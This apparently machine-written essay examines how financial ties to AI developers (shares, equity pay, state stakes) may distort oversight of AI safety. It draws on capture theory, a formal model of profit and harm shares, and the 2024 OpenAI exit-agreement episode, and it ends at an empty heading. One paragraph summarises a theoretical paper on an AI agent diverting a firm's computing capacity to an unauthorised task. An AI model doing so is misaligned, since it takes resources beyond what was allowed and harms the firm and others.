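# Economic dependence on AI developers and the democratic oversight of AI safety

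## Who oversees AI developers, and what would count as distorted oversight

Many of the people and institutions that oversee AI companies also stand to gain or lose money through them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI discussed giving the US government a 5% stake in the company. The talks were still very preliminary, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. A week earlier, OpenAI had delayed the wide release of its newest model, GPT-5.6, at the Trump administration's request, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026). Under such a deal, the officials who decide how soon OpenAI may sell its most powerful models would work for one of its shareholders.

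An AI developer is a company that trains and sells advanced AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI. Economic dependence on AI developers is any tie that makes someone's income, wealth, budget or career prospects rise and fall with the developers' fortunes. Such ties include shares, salaries, research grants, campaign money, tax revenue and the hope of a future job. These ties might damage AI safety, which means preventing serious harm from AI systems, whether through misuse, accident or a system pursuing goals its makers did not intend.

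### The governance participants

No single regulator oversees AI developers. The work falls to a loose group of governance participants, meaning everyone with a part in deciding or checking the rules:

- Voters choose the people who make the rules and can remove them, though they seldom get to vote on a single question about AI.
- Legislators write statutes, control the budgets of agencies and question officials in public.
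- Officials enforce the rules, and can delay or restrict the release of a model.
- Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities. They need the model in order to do so. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the UK AI Security Institute, a British government testing body, until the United States had reviewed them, as Stan reported in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026).
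- Employees of the developers, and experts outside, can warn. Employees often know of a problem first.
- Advocacy groups campaign, for stricter rules or looser ones.

US officials used their powers heavily in 2026. In June President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary system for vetting the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. The same month, Anthropic took two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline to comply with a directive that barred foreign nationals from using them, and OpenAI limited its new model to about 20 customers whom the administration had approved. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) also quoted an objection from Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress: "No law. No process. No oversight." By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both developers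 (Constantin, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, 2026).

These powers depend on one another. Officials finished the vetting framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked for its publication. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the large companies had already read it, while developers of open-source models had mostly been left out of the preview. Campaigners cannot criticise a rule they have not seen, and voters cannot punish officials for ignoring it. An economic tie to AI developers that affects one overseer can therefore weaken others that have no such tie.

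### Why safety is a collective interest

A developer that releases a model early keeps much of the gain, in customers, revenue and a higher share price. Suppose, with invented figures, that an early release is worth $1 billion to a developer and carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $5 billion, five times the gain. But a company cannot lose more than it owns. If this one is worth $50 billion, its own expected loss is only $0.5 billion, so the release is still worth making from its point of view. Everyone else bears the remaining $4.5 billion of expected harm.

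A person or group's profit share is the fraction of AI developers' total profits that goes to them, and their harm share is the fraction of AI's total expected harm that falls on them. In the example, where there is only one developer, its owners have a profit share of 100% and a harm share of 10%. Most citizens have little or no profit share, and their harm shares are small individually but very large combined. Each citizen also has little reason to work alone for protection from an accident, because that protection also reaches people who did nothing to secure it.

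Markets partly compensate for distorted oversight. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026) presents a theoretical model of companies that build products on a developer's AI and bear costs when it misbehaves. In the model, these companies will pay more for safer AI, which gives the developer a reason to invest in safety, and competition among them generally raises that investment. This incentive extends only to harms that the developer's paying customers bear.

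*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) examines what happens beyond that point. It models an AI agent that diverts part of a firm's computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task. As useful work becomes scarcer, each further unit of it earns more profit, so an agent that cares at all about the firm's business has more reason to return to it. When the diversion also harms other firms, however, the investors who paid for the capacity do not bear all of the harm. The prospect of a common loss then worsens the problem by lowering the reward the agent expects from useful work. Both papers are theoretical, and neither measures what a real developer spends on safety.

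Experts see a similar mismatch between those most vulnerable to AI risks and those with the power to reduce them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which 272 specialists rated 24 AI risks anonymously, read one another's reasons and could then revise their ratings. The panel judged AI users and the general public most vulnerable, and placed the main responsibility on developers, governments, regulators and standards bodies. Competitive racing, in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead, was one of the two risks with the highest average severity. The findings come from a wide panel, but they are judgments about the next five years rather than observed damage.

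### Dependence, conflict of interest and capture

Economic dependence, which writers on this subject often confuse with related ideas, is only a financial tie. An engineer with equity in a developer has such a tie, and so does a testing laboratory that gets half its budget from the companies it tests. Equity is ownership in a company, as shares or rights to shares, and it vests when the holder has earned it, usually by staying for some years. Neither the engineer nor the laboratory has done anything wrong just by having a financial tie.

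A conflict of interest is a situation in which a private interest could affect how someone carries out a public duty, whether or not it does. An official who owns shares in Google's parent company and must rule on the release of a Google model has a conflict of interest. The official can remove it by stepping aside from the decision (recusal) or selling the shares (divestment). In the Delphi study, Saeri and colleagues disclose that some of their panellists may work for organisations with commercial interests in AI, which is not evidence that anyone's ratings were biased. They reported the answers only in aggregate to limit the effect of such interests.

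Regulatory capture is policy that serves the regulated industry at the public's expense because of the industry's influence. If the largest developers' lobbyists persuade a legislature to exempt those developers from safety testing, and the exemption leaves the public less safe, that is capture, even if no legislator owns shares in those developers.

Structural dependence is a government's reliance on business investment for growth, jobs and revenue, and it can influence policy without any lobbying. A minister who expects a strict testing law to send a planned data centre abroad may drop the law before any company has asked. In a 1982 article, the political scientist Charles Lindblom compared the market to a prison because reforms that businesses dislike are automatically punished by lost investment.

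### From Stigler to Lessig

The economist George Stigler gave the study of capture its modern form in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971). He proposed that industries, as a rule, acquire the regulation that governs them, and that it works mainly to their advantage. He granted that some rules burden industries, but saw these as exceptions. Established industries often want protection from new rivals more than a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would soon attract newcomers to share it. Stigler's example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices, though $2.5 billion in cash would have been worth as much to the industry.

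Stigler also tested the idea on trucks, which in the early 1930s were taking freight from the railways. Every state limited their size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more and so competed with trains. Across 48 states, the limits on four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where the railways specialised in long hauls and so faced less competition from trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation. The third fits poorly with a theory of pure private interest, since keeping heavy trucks off weak roads benefits the public.

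Drawing on the economist Mancur Olson, Stigler explained that voters put up with regulatory capture because a compact group of producers can organise, while scattered consumers who each lose a little cannot. ProMarket (2021), the University of Chicago's publication on competition and regulation, traces the capture theory to this contrast. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the theory to technology and expects companies like Google and Facebook to shape the rules meant to restrain them. AI safety fits the pattern closely, since the compact group is a handful of developers and the scattered group is nearly everybody else.

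Later scholars accepted Stigler's mechanism but doubted his general rule. A fiftieth-anniversary essay on ProMarket lists overclaiming first among five core weaknesses in his article. The article also never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. In *Regulatory Capture* (2006), a review of the field, the economist Ernesto Dal Bó distinguished two uses of the term. The narrow use refers to regulated monopolies coming to manipulate the agencies that should control them, and the broad use to special interests influencing any kind of state action, from taxes to research policy. The broad use suits AI better, because much of the argument is over rules and agencies that do not yet exist.

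It also allows for capture that produces too little regulation. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) reports on 17 interview sessions with AI policy experts, most of whom feared weak rules or none. Stigler's model would instead predict strict rules that keep competitors out. Capture doesn't require a crime. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) lists the usual routes as gaps in expertise, power over the agenda, and the revolving door (people moving between jobs in government and jobs in the industry it regulates).

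In *Republic, Lost* (2011), the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig argues that the framers of the US Constitution meant Congress to depend on the people alone, but members who must constantly raise campaign money come to depend on their funders as well. They learn what those funders like without striking a bargain with any of them. Lessig calls this "dependence corruption", in which an institution answers to the people who pay for it even though nobody takes a bribe. The idea also applies to any body that depends on a developer's money, including a university laboratory or a testing firm. Having honest staff doesn't fully prevent the problem, because they too know where next year's budget comes from.

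### A test for distortion

Lessig considers the second dependence itself a corruption. A narrower standard is more useful for judging evidence, since nearly everyone has some tie to a large industry. Under that standard, a tie distorts oversight only if it changes a participant's decision and the change goes against the public interest.

Oversight is distorted when officials' personal interest in a developer changes their decisions in a way that matters to the public. Suppose an agency may hold a model for 30 days of tests, and officials who hope to work for the developer release it after ten. If the results were clean and colleagues without such hopes would also have stopped at ten, the officials' hopes made no difference. If those colleagues would have tested for all 30 days, the hopes changed the decision, but they did the public no harm if the remaining tests would only have repeated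 earlier ones. Distortion can also make oversight stricter, as when a legislator who owns shares in one developer votes for a burden that falls only on its rival.

Wei and colleagues define capture similarly, as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. They exclude harmless influence and policy failures in which industry had no part. The test for distortion is wider in one respect, because it is based on ties rather than pressure and so also covers a minister who drops a law without being asked.

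Nobody can observe what officials would have decided without the economic tie. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company made "many changes" during talks with officials before releasing its model, but he gave no details (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*, 2026). An outsider cannot tell from that remark what the officials first asked for or what they gave up. Researchers therefore have to rely on comparisons, such as between similar officials with and without shares in AI developers.

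The second half of the test is even harder to apply, because people disagree about the right level of AI safety. The experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, beneficial use in seven and innovation in three. Someone who puts innovation first may welcome a light rule that someone who puts safety first sees as capture. Dickinson holds that ordinary law on fraud, injury and contract can already deal with most of the issues AI raises, and that hurried new statutes entrench the largest firms. On that view, a legislature that passes no AI law may be serving the public well. Other groups besides AI developers also have interests to protect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points to lawyers, health care, education and the media, whose incomes AI threatens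 and who could bend the rules to their own advantage.

Disagreement of this kind probably explains part of the dispute over whether capture has already happened. Most of the experts interviewed in early 2024 did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, and Wei and colleagues warned against premature accusations. Two years later, Birhane and colleagues, in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), called on policymakers and the public to treat capture as an emergency. Policy had changed in the meantime, but the two papers may also differ on how much regulation the public interest requires. Critics can avoid this problem by holding participants to a standard that the participants themselves set beforehand. If an agency publishes a risk threshold and then waives it for one company, critics can object without first agreeing on the ideal threshold. This works only when the standard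 is public, which the White House framework was not.

Industry can also be right. After the government's action against Anthropic in June 2026, the security expert Alex Stamos said that almost nobody in cybersecurity believed it had a factual basis. Stamos had reviewed an analysis of research on Fable by Amazon and found no risk that other public models did not share, O'Brien reported. Stamos is an executive at an AI security company, and Amazon is Anthropic's main cloud computing backer. Those ties are good reasons to check the argument, but they do not refute it. The government lifted its curbs on Anthropic's models on 30 June, which is consistent with officials either correcting a mistake or giving in to pressure. To tell which, one would need to know what evidence the officials had and whether they would have accepted the same argument from someone with nothing to gain.

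## How a financial stake changes the level of safety a person prefers

The level of safety a person prefers depends on how their share of AI developers' profits compares with their share of the harm. A person who profits may therefore not want weak safety rules, and someone who earns nothing from developers may still want the wrong ones. A small model makes this comparison exact, using invented numbers only as an illustration.

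### A model with one rule

Suppose a legislature is choosing how strict to make a safety rule for AI developers. The strictness, r, runs from 0 (no rule) to 1 (the strictest rule possible). A rule of strictness r costs developers a·r²/2 in lost profit and prevents b·r of expected harm, where a and b are fixed sums of money. Each equal increase in strictness therefore prevents the same amount of harm but costs more than the last, as when developers begin with cheap tests and end with long delays.

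Society's net gain is b·r − a·r²/2. Tightening the rule is worthwhile until the next step costs as much as the harm it prevents. This happens where a·r = b, so the best level for society, r*, is b/a. With a = $200 million and b = $100 million, r* is 0.5. The rule then prevents $50 million of harm at a cost of $25 million, for a net gain of $25 million. The strictest rule would prevent $100 million of harm at a cost of $100 million, for no net gain.

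A self-interested person counts only their own part of these sums. With a profit share s and a harm share h, they gain h·b·r and lose s·a·r²/2, so their preferred strictness is

r = (h/s) · r*

or 1 if the formula gives more than 1.

In a hypothetical country of 100 people who each bear 1% of the harm, someone with 1% of the profits prefers a strictness of 0.5, the best level for society. Someone with 2% of the profits prefers 0.25. At 0.5 this person would avoid $500,000 of harm but lose $500,000 of profit, whereas at 0.25 they would have a net gain of $125,000. Someone with 0.5% of the profits prefers 1, the strictest rule.

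A person's interest therefore matches everyone else's when their stake is in proportion to the harm they face, and diverges when it is larger or smaller. Society's net gain would fall from $25 million to $18.75 million if the person with 2% of the profits set the rule, and to zero if the person with 0.5% did. So banning officials from owning shares does not by itself align their private interest with the public's, because a purely selfish official with no shares would want the strictest rule whatever it cost.

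Economists have found the same result in models of pollution. *Firm Ownership and Pollution* (Kwok, Spiro and van Benthem, 2025) considers a company deciding whether to pay for a project that cuts its emissions. Everyone in a population of N people benefits equally, but the owners bear the cost in proportion to their shares. An owner with a share of 1/N supports every project whose total benefit exceeds its cost, and no others. Owners with larger shares reject some worthwhile projects, and those with much smaller shares support some that cost more than they are worth.

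*Voting on Public Goods* (Döttling, Levit and colleagues, 2024) models citizens who vote on a subsidy for companies that invest in a public good, such as a cleaner environment. Each citizen's preferred subsidy depends on their personal benefit divided by their average stake across all companies, which has the same form as h/s. The model also allows some of the subsidy to go to wasteful spending, which lowers every citizen's preferred subsidy by the same proportion. Similarly, if a safety rule makes developers produce useless paperwork, everyone has a reason to want a looser rule, whatever they own.

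The average stake matters because a public rule applies to every company. Suppose an official sells $1 million of shares in one AI developer and puts the money into a fund that holds shares in all of them. The official now has a smaller stake in any one company and, as a shareholder, would want each to do more for the public. The switch also removes a reason to favour one developer over another. But the official's total stake in the industry is the same, so their conflict of interest over general safety rules is unchanged.

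### How much public spirit offsets a stake

Few people are purely selfish. Public spirit can enter the model as a weight, λ, that a person puts on society's total gain compared with their own. Preferred strictness becomes

r = ((h + λ)/(s + λ)) · r*

and approaches r* as λ grows.

If a $1 trillion company represents the whole industry, an official who owns $1 million of its shares has a profit share of 0.000001. In a country of 340 million people who bear the harm equally, the official's harm share is about 0.000000003, and a stake in proportion to it would be about $2,900. With no public spirit, the official prefers almost no rule, at about 0.3% of r*. With λ = 0.000001, they prefer about half of r*, and with λ = 0.00001, about 91%.

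These weights are very small. An official with λ = 0.000001 would give up $1 only if the country gained at least $1 million as a result. The table shows preferred strictness as a percentage of r* for this official and for two others with different holdings in the same company.

| Shares held | λ = 0 | λ = 0.000001 | λ = 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 29% | 99% | 99.9% |
| $1 million | 0.3% | 50% | 91% |
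| $100 million | 0.003% | 1% | 9% |

In a large country, an official's preference depends almost entirely on whether their public spirit, λ, is larger or smaller than their profit share. A very small λ is enough to neutralise a $10,000 holding, but even the largest λ in the table barely affects the preference of an official who holds $100 million. On this model, conflict-of-interest rules should concentrate on large holdings. Public spirit also moderates the preference of an official without shares, who prefers almost exactly r* once λ reaches 0.000001. The weakness of this result is that nobody can observe an official's λ, and officials have good reason to overstate it.

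### Roemer on ownership and pollution

The economist John Roemer applied similar reasoning to whole societies in "Would Economic Democracy Decrease the Amount of Public Bads?" (1993). A public bad is a harm that everyone in a society bears, such as pollution. Many public bads raise profits. If a small and politically powerful class receives most of those profits, it has a strong reason to press for more pollution than others want. Roemer argued that a more equal distribution of profits would therefore tend to reduce public bads. Yunker (2003), in *Capital Wealth Inequality and Public Bads*, points out that this is an argument against concentrated ownership rather than against capitalism. Wealth or inheritance taxes could have the same effect as the market socialism that Roemer favoured.

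Roemer gave a compact model of this effect in an endnote to his 1994 book *A Future for Socialism*. A household's welfare equals its income, which is a wage plus a share of all profits, minus the damage it suffers from pollution. That damage grows with the square of the pollution. Looser limits on pollution raise both wages and profits, but by less with each step. The household wants pollution to rise until the extra income no longer exceeds the extra damage. A larger profit share increases the extra income without changing the damage, so a household with a larger share always prefers more pollution.

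This version is more realistic than the model of the safety rule because it includes wages. A household with no shares still wants some pollution, because its wage depends on production. By the same logic, people whose jobs depend on AI may accept some risk from it even if they own no shares.

*Limited Privatization in the Presence of Public Bads* (Roemer, 1993) treats the distribution of shares as a result of people's choices. Every citizen starts with an equal share of every company, but some are otherwise rich and some poor. They trade, then vote on how much pollution to allow, and then the companies produce. When money can buy shares, the poor sell many of theirs to the rich to consume more right away. Each sale makes sense for the seller because one person's holding hardly affects the vote, but together the sales create a class of large owners who want high pollution. Roemer compared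 this with a system in which shares trade only for coupons. Everyone receives the same number of coupons and nobody may sell them for money, so ownership stays broad.

Roemer calculated examples for this model rather than proving a general result. He represented the vote as a weighted average of the welfare of rich, middle-income and poor citizens. When the rich had a weight of 0.24, which Roemer considered plausible, pollution was 50% higher in the economy where money could buy shares than in the coupon economy. Poor and middle-income citizens were better off with coupons at every weight he tried, and the rich were worse off. Companies also invested less in the coupon economy, which is a disadvantage if the investment is useful.

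Yunker showed that under other standard assumptions, ownership can have no effect on how much pollution a household prefers. This happens in a version of the model where households choose how much to work, and both production and preferences take a common mathematical form called Cobb-Douglas. Looser limits then raise every household's income by the same percentage. Because households weigh this percentage gain against the percentage loss in environmental quality, rich and poor households prefer the same level of pollution.

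With a more flexible form, the effect can go either way, depending on how easily companies can substitute pollution for labour. Yunker calculated an example with two households, one owning 90% of the capital and the other 10%. The richer household preferred about 28% more pollution than the poorer one when substitution was easy, and about 21% less when it was hard.

This is a serious objection to the model of the safety rule too, because that model counts harm in dollars and gives everyone the same harm share. Rich people will usually pay more than poor people to avoid the same risk of death. If the amount a person would pay for safety rises in proportion to their shareholding, h/s stays constant and a larger stake doesn't change the level of safety they prefer. Döttling and colleagues describe a similar tension in *Shareholder Voting and Citizen Democracy Interact in Providing Public "Goods"*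 (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024). Wealthier citizens may want more of a public good because they can better afford it, but their large stakes also make them pay more of its cost.

The question is therefore empirical. Yunker cites a 1997 study by Matthew Kahn and John Matsusaka, who found that richer districts in California tended to oppose environmental initiatives more than poorer ones did. That fits Roemer's view, although a district's wealth is only a rough guide to how many shares its voters own, and the study did not concern AI.

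### Could broad ownership align interests?

If large owners want too little safety and people without shares want too much, giving everyone an equal share should bring both groups to the right level. In the earlier example of a country of 100 people, suppose ten people own 10% of the industry each and the other ninety own nothing. The owners prefer a strictness of 0.05, and everyone else prefers 1. If political influence follows wealth, strictness is set at 0.05 and the country has a net gain of $4.75 million. If the majority decides, strictness is set at 1 and there is no net gain. If each person owned 1% of the industry, all 100 would prefer 0.5, so nobody would have a financial reason to lobby for a different level, and the country would gain the full $25 million.

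In slides for a talk on *Voting on Public Goods*, Döttling, Levit and colleagues (2025) also describe the conflict between these groups, and they add households that own no shares. Unless these households pay for the public good through taxes, they want more of it because they bear none of its cost. The slides also consider a system in which campaign money gives wealthy citizens more political weight, which leaves less wealthy households worse represented.

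Citizens can also share equal ownership of only part of the industry, for example through a public wealth fund, a state-run investment fund whose returns are paid to citizens or spent on their behalf. Suppose such a fund owns a fraction f of the industry and pays everyone the same dividend, and citizens bear all of the harm. Each citizen's profit share is then f times their harm share, so they prefer r*/f. If the fund owns a tenth of the industry, that is ten times r*, and a self-interested citizen still wants the strictest rule. An equal dividend can make citizens less strict, but it can never make them prefer a level below r* as long as they bear all of the harm. A 5% stake like the one OpenAI discussed with the US government would leave their preferred level far above r*.

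Spreading shares more evenly among existing owners doesn't always lead a company to spend more on cutting pollution. Kwok and colleagues give the example of a company whose six owners hold 7%, 10%, 15%, 15%, 20% and 33%, and vote in proportion to their shares. The owner with 20% has the deciding vote. If the largest owner gives 6% of the company to the smallest, the deciding vote passes to an owner with 15%, who wants more spent on cutting pollution. If the same 6% goes to the owner with 20%, that owner keeps the deciding vote but now holds 26% and wants less spent. Transferring shares to someone who owned none before never reduces the amount the deciding voter wants spent.

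Roemer's model adds the practical condition that people must not be able to sell their shares. Otherwise the rich may buy out the poor, ending the equal distribution. A fund that pays citizens dividends without giving them shares to sell would meet this condition, though a later government could still sell the fund's assets.

### Harm to foreigners and future people

Broad ownership within one country works badly if much of the harm falls outside it. A country that receives all of the profits but bears only a twentieth of the harm prefers a strictness of one twentieth of r*, however equally its citizens share the profits. In the example, that is 0.025 instead of 0.5. This would roughly describe the United States, which has about 4% of the world's population, if an AI catastrophe would threaten everyone equally and American companies made all of the profits.

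A public wealth fund whose dividend is harmless when all of the damage stays at home can distort citizens' preferences when most of the damage falls abroad. If citizens bear a twentieth of the harm and their fund owns a tenth of the industry, they prefer half of r*. Without the fund, they would prefer the strictest rule. If the fund owned less than a twentieth of the industry, they would prefer a level at or above r*.

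People who are not yet born have no vote and no shares. *The Political Economy of the Environment* (2022), a handbook chapter, gives this as one reason why people who profit from environmental damage can leave others to bear the harm. Other reasons are that victims may not know what is harming them and may have less wealth and power. If nine-tenths of AI's expected harm would fall on future generations, a living population that owned the whole industry would prefer a tenth of r*. Public spirit corrects this only when it extends to future generations, so an official who cares deeply about the people now living in the country, but not about those who come later, will still choose too weak a rule.

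### Catastrophes that destroy wealth

The harm considered so far is a monetary loss that doesn't reduce the value of anyone's shares. A catastrophe that killed everyone would also make those shares worthless, which gives shareholders a financial reason to prevent it.

Suppose the official with $1 million of shares in the $1 trillion company now has no public spirit. Suppose also that the strictest rule would cost the company a tenth of its value, or $100 billion (so a = $200 billion), and would cut the chance of the catastrophe by one percentage point. If the official values their own life at $10 million, the strictest rule is worth $100,000 to them in personal safety and another $10,000 in protection for the shares. The model then gives a preferred strictness of 0.55. If the rule would instead cut the risk by two points, this selfish official would want it at full strength.

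This is consistent with the earlier result that the same official wants only 0.3% of what society wants, because the harm is so large. If all 340 million lives have the same value, b is $34 trillion and b/a is 170, far above the strictest possible rule, and even 0.3% of 170 is about 0.5. For owners, the fear of losing the value of their shares is enough to set a lower limit on the strictness they will accept. Someone who owned the entire company, and whose own life counted for almost nothing compared with a trillion dollars, would still want a strictness of about 0.05.

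A financial stake should therefore distort a person's views on moderate harms, such as fraud or local accidents, more than their views on human extinction, provided they believe the extinction risk is real. An official who thinks the strictest rule would cut the risk by only a tenth of a point prefers a strictness of 0.055. Much of the disagreement over AI safety is about estimates of this kind.

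### Visible dividends and benefits to users

People can act only on the gains and losses they notice, and they see a dividend in their bank account but not an accident that a safety test prevented. Suppose a citizen owns 1% of the industry and bears 1% of the harm but notices only a fifth of that harm. They would prefer a strictness of 0.1, although their true interest is 0.5. Equal ownership would then fail even in a country that bore all of the harm itself. The bias could reverse after a widely reported disaster, when people may overestimate the chance of another. The model cannot show how strongly small dividends affect real voters, which would require experiments.

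Safety rules can also hurt the people who use AI. Delaying a medical model reduces its developer's sales and deprives patients of any benefit the model would have given them. Suppose users lose as much from the rule as developers do, and everyone uses AI equally. The best level for society then falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A person with no shares now prefers 0.5 instead of 1, because the strictest rule would take away something they value. A person with 2% of the profits prefers about 0.17, which is two-thirds of the best level, up from half. Benefits to users bring both groups' preferences closer to the level that is best for society, and help explain why people without shares in AI companies do not all demand the strictest rules.

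The model also assumes that stricter rules always lower profits. But established companies may gain from a rule if it keeps out rivals, as Stigler's oil quota illustrates. A shareholder in such a company might want a stricter rule than society does, and the formula would then get the direction of the bias wrong.

### Motivated reasoning

In all of these examples, people know their interests and calculate accordingly. Financial ties can also influence people without any calculation, through motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge evidence in favour of the conclusion one wants to reach. In a 1990 review, "The Case for Motivated Reasoning", the psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people can believe what suits them only if they have reasons that seem good enough to convince a neutral observer. Their wishes affect which reasons they look for and how hard they test them.

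In an experiment that Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1995, pairs of participants read the file of a lawsuit over a road accident and tried to negotiate a settlement, one as the plaintiff and the other as the defendant. They also guessed what a judge had awarded, with a bonus for coming close. Plaintiffs guessed higher sums than defendants, although both had read the same file. When participants learned their roles before reading it, 28% of pairs failed to settle, compared with 6% when they learned their roles afterwards. Knowing their roles seems to have affected how participants read the evidence, despite the bonus for accuracy. A short negotiation in a laboratory is very different from an official's work on AI, but officials also read complicated evidence while knowing which conclusion would benefit them financially.

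In the model, motivated reasoning changes a person's estimate of b, the harm that a rule would prevent. If an official cares only about the public but owns shares that lead them to estimate b at $50 million instead of $100 million, they will choose a strictness of 0.25. The selfish person with 2% of the profits made the same choice, but the official sincerely believes it is best for everyone. Caring about the public protected against the influence of small holdings in the earlier calculation, but it does not protect against a biased estimate of harm.

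The size of the stake may also matter less when the bias comes from motivated reasoning. A calculating official with $10,000 of shares and a little public spirit prefers 99% of r*. Nobody knows whether motivated reasoning weakens in the same way as the stake shrinks, and the hope of a job or loyalty to former colleagues could produce it in someone who owns no shares. Motivated reasoning is easy with AI risk because qualified experts disagree widely about how likely a catastrophe is, so a person who wants reassurance can find it from a respectable source. The bias can also make people too strict, since someone whose income depends on public alarm about AI has a reason to accept weak evidence of danger.

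The remedies also differ. If an official knowingly favours a weak rule to protect the value of their shares, selling the shares removes that reason. But an official who has spent years reading the evidence while holding shares may still believe the risk is small after selling them, though a clear test result might change their mind.

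## Employees of AI developers: equity, silence and speaking out

The people who know most about an AI developer's safety problems usually own part of the company. Employees run the internal tests, read the logs when a model misbehaves and know which warnings managers set aside, while officials and outside evaluators mostly see what the developer shows them. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff have debated whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Under such a policy, customers and journalists could not find faults by using the models, so employees would be almost the only people to see them.

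Employees also have bargaining power that most participants in governance lack, because a developer cannot easily replace its senior researchers. Whether employees use that power for the public depends partly on what they would lose by speaking out, and much of that loss comes from how developers pay them.

### How pay in equity works

Developers pay staff partly in equity because it saves cash and gives people a reason to stay. A new employee receives either options, which are rights to buy shares later at a fixed price, or restricted stock units, which are promises of free shares. The company decides how large the grant is and whether to make more.

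Equity commonly vests over four years, with a quarter vesting at the end of the first year and the rest in monthly or quarterly portions after that. An employee who leaves or is dismissed normally loses whatever has not vested.

Even vested equity in a private company is hard to sell, because there is no public market for the shares and a sale usually requires the company's consent. Many companies therefore organise tender offers, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. The company chooses the date, decides who may take part and limits how much each person may sell, so it can leave a former employee holding shares worth millions on paper with no way to sell them. A stock market listing removes most of this power, because staff can sell to anyone after the lock-up, a period following the listing when insiders have agreed not to sell.

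Suppose an engineer receives options on 100,000 shares at $3 each, vesting over four years. After two years the shares trade at $83, so the engineer has $4 million in vested options and $4 million still to vest. The engineer then publishes a warning about a model. If the warning takes 1% off the share price, the engineer loses $83,000. If the company dismisses the engineer for it, the engineer loses the unvested $4 million. The model in the previous section included only losses that depend on the company's profits, like the $83,000. The company's power over unvested equity can matter far more to an employee deciding whether to speak.

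Real holdings can be larger than this. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that before Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, its employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price of $2.91 and more than 1.1 billion units of other equity. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the total at $232 billion for roughly 5,300 employees, or about $44 million each on average. The distribution is very uneven. Cameron cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and 600 early ones more than $100 million. In the previous section's model, a person with $10 million in a $1 trillion company prefers only half the best level of strictness, even at the highest level of public spirit in that section's table.

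### The OpenAI exit agreements

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had used vested equity to keep former employees quiet. Departing employees received an agreement that forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would break it, according to the extract in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. According to a passage of Piper's article reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity.

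The threat was unusual because it concerned pay that people had already earned. An employee who turns down extra severance money offered in return for silence is no worse off than before, but OpenAI offered departing staff nothing beyond the equity they already had. Such a provision was fairly uncommon in Silicon Valley, according to AllSides' *Leaked OpenAI documents reveal aggressive tactics toward former employees* (2024). The termination letter gave people 60 days to sign a release to keep their vested units, and in two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days. The papers of the holding company that managed the equity also allowed it to stop former employees from selling.

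Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left in 2024. He told Vox that he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle advanced AI responsibly. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk. Kokotajlo estimated that this equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

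Sam Altman replied the day after Piper's first article that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. He wrote that the provision should never have been in the documents and that he had not known about it. Days later Vox published papers signed by Altman and other senior executives, which Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* took as a sign that he did know. The signatures show that the provision had reached the company's top executives, though they may not have read every clause of such long documents.

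On 23 May OpenAI told former staff that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It released most of them from the ban on criticism, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported, and promised to drop the clause from its standard exit papers. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity, but when he refused to sign he could not have known that he would.

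Nobody knows how much criticism the agreements prevented, because warnings that people decided not to give can't be counted. Former employees described different experiences in *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, an online thread that asked them what they had signed. One had signed the release but assumed that OpenAI could not enforce a strict reading of it. This person had sold all their OpenAI equity the year before, to avoid a conflict of interest in their work with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and did not recall thinking that the company could take the equity back. The threat of losing equity would have had little effect on people who hadn't noticed it or had none left to lose, and the most effect on those who had read the papers closely and had most of their savings in OpenAI.

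### The revolt of November 2023

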